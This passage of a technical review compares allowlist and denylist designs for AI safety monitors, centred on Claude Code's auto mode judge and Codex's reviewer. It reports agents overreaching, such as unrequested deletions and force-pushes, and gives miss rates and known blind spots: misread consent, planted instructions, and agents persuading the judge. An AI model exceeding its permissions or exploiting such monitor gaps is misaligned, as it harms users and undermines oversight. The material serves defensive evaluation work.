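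Axelsson also compared published results for the older detectors, and on false alarms these favoured the denylist, the opposite of Uber's result. The anomaly detectors, which work from a learned allowlist, raised false alarms at least ten times as often as the target of one in 100,000. The best signature detector, which works from a denylist, came close to the target. However, the anomaly results came from a single study, other signature detectors also missed the target by a factor of ten, and signature detectors caught far fewer attacks when the attacks were new. One detector that had learned from records of normal program behaviour also came close to the target. The results probably differ from Uber's because anomaly detectors had to learn what was normal from examples, while in Uber's benchmark the allowlist defined it.

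### Do other comparisons agree?

Other researchers have mostly added a list to an existing monitor instead of giving one judge each list in turn. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a small text classifier, tested letting a list of harm categories override the model's general verdict on a chatbot's response. It measured performance by F1, a score that falls with both misses and false blocks. The list raised F1 from 88.9 to 91.0 on one benchmark and lowered it slightly on three others, so the average stayed at 82.7. One of those three consists partly of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and there the model sometimes reacted to surface cues when it used the list. The result is much like Uber's, in that the list led to both more catches and more false blocks.

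Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), who work for a company that sells such monitors, propose in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that this trade-off is unavoidable, so any attempt to reduce misses must make a monitor less useful or less convenient. The claim is too strong as a general law. When Uber refined its allowlist, misses fell from 99 to 47 while false blocks barely changed, from 37 to 36. The trade-off holds when a team only makes the same monitor stricter, but a clearer policy can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

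Training a classifier on both lists can also help. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers trained to block information about chemical weapons, using examples generated from written lists of forbidden and permitted categories. The permitted categories included ordinary chemistry and harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as planning a bank robbery, because these classifiers weren't meant to block them. Adding the examples from permitted categories improved robustness by over 40% compared with using only a fixed pool of other harmless text alongside the forbidden examples.

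Examples of permitted text help a classifier catch forbidden text because the researchers set the blocking threshold according to how the classifier scores harmless requests. If it can tell ordinary chemistry from weapons chemistry, the threshold can be stricter without blocking more chemistry students' questions. The classifiers still made mistakes near the boundary between the two, wrongly blocking 1.5% of the questions in one chemistry test and 26% in a harder one.

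*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses a similar design. Each of its 29 files on forbidden content also describes legitimate uses close to the boundary, and another 17 files cover only harmless content.

These results don't contradict Uber's, because the two systems use permitted categories differently. Anthropic's classifier uses them to show where a prohibition ends, and text that resembles neither list can still pass, whereas Uber's allowlist uses them to define everything the agent may do. A team with a denylist can therefore benefit from writing down permitted cases near each prohibition without switching to denying everything unlisted.

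Uber's high scores on out-of-scope messages may not hold against people who disguise their requests. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as 21 specialised assistants, with permitted and forbidden behaviour written into each prompt. There was no separate monitor, so the assistant itself had to refuse. The researchers asked each assistant unrelated exam questions, first plainly and then disguised as part of its job, for example as a choice of category on a form.

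| Model | Plain out-of-scope questions refused | Disguised questions refused | Legitimate questions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 99.2% | 94.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95.1% | 95.2% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 63.4% | 99.1% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 69.7% | 4.2% | 99.6% |

Having both lists wasn't enough for the weaker models. Lei and colleagues also built up the prompt one paragraph at a time. Llama-3.3 refused 18% of the plain questions with only the first paragraph, 85% with six paragraphs, and 71% with all eight. Since the prompts also contained examples and advice on resisting manipulation, the test can't separate the effects of the two lists.

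A reminder to go back to the prompt before answering raised Llama-3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions from 4% to 85%, and the model still accepted 98% of legitimate ones. The same reminder lowered Gemma-3 (27B)'s acceptance rate for legitimate questions from 74% to 37%.

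## How do deployed agent monitors combine the two lists?

Developers of coding agents mostly use both lists, each for the decisions it suits. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, where an LLM judge reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview on one business plan. By late November 2026, it was the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan.

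### Before the judge

Auto mode puts each action through a fixed sequence of checks, and the first one that applies usually settles the matter. In outline, Anthropic's documentation gives this order:

1. The user's own pattern rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule refers it to the user, and an allow rule passes it.
2. A built-in allowlist. Actions that only read something pass, and so do edits to files in the project folder, apart from some protected files.
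3. The judge, which reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands and requests to websites.

The second step covers actions that change nothing or are easy to reverse. Anthropic lets project edits through because developers can review them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. These actions are also among the most common a coding agent takes, so the allowlist avoids many calls to the judge.

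The first step lets a team fix some decisions in advance. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes. A deny rule always blocks the commands it matches, whatever the user has asked for. The judge has to catch any other dangerous commands.

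A command that matches an allow rule, however, never reaches the judge. Auto mode already ignores the broadest allow rules. Anthropic also offers a setting that suspends all allow rules for shell commands, so the judge reviews nearly every shell command. With this setting on, the agent has to wait for a verdict on commands it could otherwise run immediately.

### Prohibited acts and trusted places

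The judge's own rules are sentences, and they have four levels of precedence:

1. Hard prohibitions block an action whatever the user has asked for.
2. Soft prohibitions block an action unless one of the next two levels lifts the block.
3. Exceptions lift a soft prohibition in specified cases, such as installing software that the project already lists as a requirement.
4. Explicit user intent lifts any remaining soft prohibition, but only if the user described the exact action.

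The judge applies a denylist, meaning that it allows any action that matches no prohibition. In late November, Anthropic's documentation listed about 45 kinds of action that the judge blocks by default. They include mass deletion of cloud storage, disabling tests that protect security, and force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history.

Many of these prohibitions depend on where an action is aimed, and for that the judge uses an allowlist. By default it trusts only the project folder and the online repositories connected to the project when the session began. Every other destination counts as external until the user names it. For prohibitions of this kind, the rule is roughly:

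block *x* if *a*(*x*) is in *D* and *d*(*x*) is not in *T*

A monitor can combine the two lists by blocking an act when its kind is on the list of prohibited acts and its destination is not on the list of trusted places. It may then miss a harmful act whose kind isn't on the first list, and it will wrongly block a listed act sent to a safe destination that isn't on the second.

Anthropic can use the same list of acts for all its customers, as antivirus companies do, but each customer has to name its own trusted places. A company trusts far fewer places than there are things its agents might usefully do, so the list of places is easier to complete.

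The following table shows how several actions by a coding agent would fare:

| Proposed action | What decides | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a line in a project file | Built-in allowlist | Passes |
| Run the tests, for which the user has a narrow allow rule | The user's pattern rule | Passes |
| Save a report to company storage that nobody has named as trusted | Judge: the storage counts as external | Stopped |
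| Force-push after the user wrote "clean up the repo" | Judge: soft prohibition, no specific consent | Stopped |
| Force-push after the user wrote "force-push this branch" | Judge: soft prohibition, lifted by consent | Passes |
| Send secret keys to an outside site at the user's request | Judge: hard prohibition | Stopped |

Trusting a place lets the agent send data there, but doesn't let it delete things or use credentials there. The judge gives extra protection to sensitive places. Until the user names the company's live systems, these include any machine with "prod" or "production" in its name.

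The list of trusted places grows in response to blocked actions, much as Saltzer and Schroeder expected of a permission list. When auto mode has blocked several actions and the user hasn't named any trusted places, Claude Code offers to draft the entries. It bases the draft on the project's settings and the destinations in commands from recent sessions, and the user accepts or discards the draft as a whole.

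Users can also add prohibitions in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the judge blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban. But the judge looks for such instructions in the transcript at every check, and they can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long transcript. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule where the user needs a guarantee.

### A quick look and a careful one

In the design Anthropic published in March 2026, the judge works in two stages. The first stage answers yes or no in a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it passes the action, the action runs; otherwise, the same model rereads the same material, reasons step by step and gives the final verdict.

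The two stages therefore have different defaults. The first can be strict because its mistakes only lead to a second look. Few actions reach the second stage, so it can take longer on each one. It can also reuse most of the computation from the first stage, because only the last instruction in the prompt changes.

If the judge doesn't return a verdict the software can read, Claude Code blocks the action. After an ordinary block, the agent gets a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach rather than a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions by hand.

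### What the judge may read

The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the judge to approve something, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed. It also removes the results of tool calls, because an attacker could plant instructions in web pages and files.

Anthropic tested other inputs for the judge. When the judge was also given the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on real cases of overreach, perhaps because the transcript was longer and contained the agent's own account of events. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. In a related result, Caldwell and colleagues found that most judges could monitor security-testing agents only when given the user's request.

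Withholding tool results can hide facts the judge needs. Suppose a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job `abc123`. The judge can't tell whether the agent found that job under the user's name or guessed. Anthropic accepted this limitation to protect the judge against planted instructions, and later restored some specific facts. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code itself checks for unsaved work and passes the result to the judge.

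When one agent delegates work to another, the first agent's instruction looks like a user's message to the second agent, so every task would appear to have the user's consent. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction before the second agent starts, while the judge can still compare it with what the user wrote. It checks again when the second agent returns its work, because that agent may have read something hostile while working.

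(Anthropic's documentation describes these inputs for the requests that Claude Code sends itself. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now do the checking instead.)

### The first published error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic tested the judge on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. For each of the 52 actions, either an employee had refused it or someone had flagged it afterwards.

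| | Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 real calls | Misses, of 52 overreaching actions | Misses, of 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage released about 95% of the harmless calls that the first had flagged, but also about 11% of the overreaching actions. Whether the second stage is worth using depends on how rare overreach is. If one action in 1,000 overreaches, then by the formula used for Uber's monitor, the first stage alone would be better only if a miss did at least as much harm as about 780 false blocks. At the same rate, about five out of six blocks by the full system would still stop harmless actions. The agent can usually recover from such a block with one retry, so these errors are easier to tolerate than they would be if a customer were waiting for a refund.

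The 17% is the figure that matters most for safety, and it comes from only about nine misses. A standard way to express the uncertainty is to keep every true miss rate *p* that would make such a result unsurprising:

|9/52 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/52)

This gives a range of roughly 9% to 30%, so the true rate could be anywhere from half the published figure to nearly twice it. The same method gives a narrower range for synthetic leaks, about 4% to 7%, because that test had many more cases.

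The 52 cases include only overreach that somebody noticed, and subtler cases that people miss may also be harder for the judge to catch. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and to choose what the judge reads, which could make the result look better than it would on new cases. Since these figures were measured, Anthropic has changed the judge's default model from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

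### Misread consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified that the agent was about to overwrite history or delete something, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, the user might have asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes to a project) without mentioning force-pushing, or might have approved a similar action earlier.

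So the prohibitions mostly worked, and the errors arose in deciding when to lift them. The judges in SafePyramid and the guards that Tian and colleagues tested had similar trouble with exceptions.

The judge's instructions already treat consent as an allowlist. The user authorises what the request states, and anything the agent adds on its own is unauthorised until the user approves it. Anthropic tried to improve the wording further but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. If the judge read requests too strictly, users would have to spell out every routine step, which auto mode was meant to avoid.

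In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests that deliberately left the target or scale of an action unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. They stress that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which came from a different kind of workload.

### Prohibitions that consent cannot lift

In the March design, the judge checked its prohibitions, then the exceptions, then the user's intent. Anthropic later added hard prohibitions, which neither exceptions nor user intent can override. The built-in hard prohibition covers sending code or secrets to an external destination. Anthropic writes that a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

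With a hard prohibition, the judge no longer has to decide whether "share this with the client" covers a file of passwords, the question it most often got wrong, because it blocks the action either way. The prohibition also causes some false blocks that the user can't clear by explaining. These are a minor problem for sending out secrets, which people rarely need an agent to do, but they would be a serious one for force-pushing, which many developers do on purpose.

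"Hard" means that the rule takes precedence. The judge can still miss a violation, because it has to recognise both that an action sends out secrets and that the destination is external. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a pattern-based deny rule, which a program applies before the action reaches the judge.

An organisation can add soft prohibitions for all its developers, but an individual developer's exceptions can override them. If the organisation wants a limit that developers can't override, it has to use a hard prohibition or a deny rule.

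The soft rules have become stricter in some ways and looser in others. Anthropic described "more than twenty" block rules in March, and its November documentation lists roughly 45 kinds of blocked action. The two counts may not use the same units, but one would expect a denylist to grow as people discover new harms. Pushing changes directly to a project's main branch moved from the blocked list to the permitted list. The documentation mentions pushes to one's own repositories among the most common false blocks, so complaints may have contributed to this change.

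### Auto mode against human reviewers

In the research vendor's study of 1,053 paid testers, who refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The totals that Anthropic published show how the two sets of verdicts overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode passed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If the testers had reviewed the commands that auto mode passed, they would have caught only 6 of the 116 it missed. They refused about 5% of those, compared with 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people too.

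The study doesn't measure false blocks, so a monitor that blocked every action would have scored 100%. It also compares auto mode with people who approve one prompt after another, not with an expert who studies each command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other level of severity tested.

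This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may do riskier work. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions only. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode would look safer than it was.

At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May contained a denial by the judge, according to Vorwerck. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the judge is useful, but the figure doesn't separate justified blocks from false ones.

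### Tests by outside groups

Anthropic also had two outside groups attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks and held back a separate set. Anthropic then strengthened the judge, mainly by giving it more context for each action. On the held-back set, the improved judge caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The held-back results are good evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to attacks Anthropic had seen.

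Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection in 72 scenarios, each run ten times, on Claude Code and Codex:

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with one |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without auto mode, so auto mode's strong result is almost no evidence that the judge helps. The test is more informative about the reviewer in Codex, which prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer before the results came out.

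In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), working independently of Anthropic, compared auto mode with having no approval step. On 682 tasks in which a careless agent would cause harm, harm occurred in 14.8% under auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. But the agent safely completed 44.0% of tasks under auto mode, compared with 57.4% without an approval step, partly because it declined or stopped to ask more often.

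That is a much smaller benefit than Anthropic's studies suggest, but the test didn't use auto mode as Anthropic ships it. The judge ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and the agent was a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash. The two figures were also measured with different software around the agent, which could account for some of the gap.

A cleaner comparison in the same study kept Claude Code, the agent and the judge's model the same and changed only the information the judge received. Wu and colleagues' system runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and reports the effects to the judge before anything becomes permanent. With this system, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Like Tether, it addresses the difference between how a command looks and what it does, and here it also helped a judge that reads sentences.

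### Codex and network allowlists

Codex combines the two lists in a similar way but starts with an allowlist, a sandbox that the operating system enforces. By default, the agent can change files only in its workspace and has no network access. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes such limits for macOS, Linux and Windows.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the reviewing agent rates the risk of each request to go beyond these limits. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. A high-risk action also needs sufficient authorisation from the user and must not match any deny rule. The reviewer always denies critical-risk actions, so this category works like auto mode's hard prohibitions.

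| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What runs without a judge | Reading, project edits and actions under the user's narrow allow rules | Whatever the sandbox and the user's rules permit |
| What the judge reads | User's messages and tool calls | Also tool results and the agent's visible messages |
| What user consent can't lift | Hard prohibitions | Denial of critical-risk actions |
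| If the judge returns no verdict | Action doesn't run | Action doesn't run |
| After repeated blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session: asks the user | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews: ends the turn |

The two companies disagree most clearly about what the judge should read. OpenAI's *Auto-review* withholds only the agent's hidden reasoning from its reviewer, which can also look things up. The reviewer could therefore find out who owns job `abc123`, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written. In Anthropic's tests, its own judge did better when it read less. Neither company has published a test of both designs with the same model.

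Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, and caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. Its 9.7% miss rate can't be compared directly with auto mode's 17%, because the synthetic cases may be easier or harder than the 52 real ones. The requests users approved may not all have been harmless, because people readily click "yes". OpenAI's testers found cases in which the reviewer could be misled, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees.

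For network access, both lists can be short, and a program can apply them. Once someone turns on Codex's network filter, it blocks every external destination except those an allow rule permits, and a deny rule always overrides an allow rule. OpenAI (2026) uses both lists in its own offices. The allowlist covers expected sites, such as OpenAI's own, the denylist blocks the text-sharing site Pastebin, and Codex needs approval to reach any other site.

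NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes a similar arrangement for NemoClaw, its software for running agents in a sandbox. The sandbox blocks any destination that isn't on the list and refers it to the operator while the agent waits. OpenShell, the component that does this, also checks which program is making the connection. According to NVIDIA, the program and the destination must match the same entry in the policy. If one entry lets the version-control program reach GitHub and another lets a package installer reach its download site, neither program can use the other's permission. With a plain list of destinations, every program on the machine could reach both.
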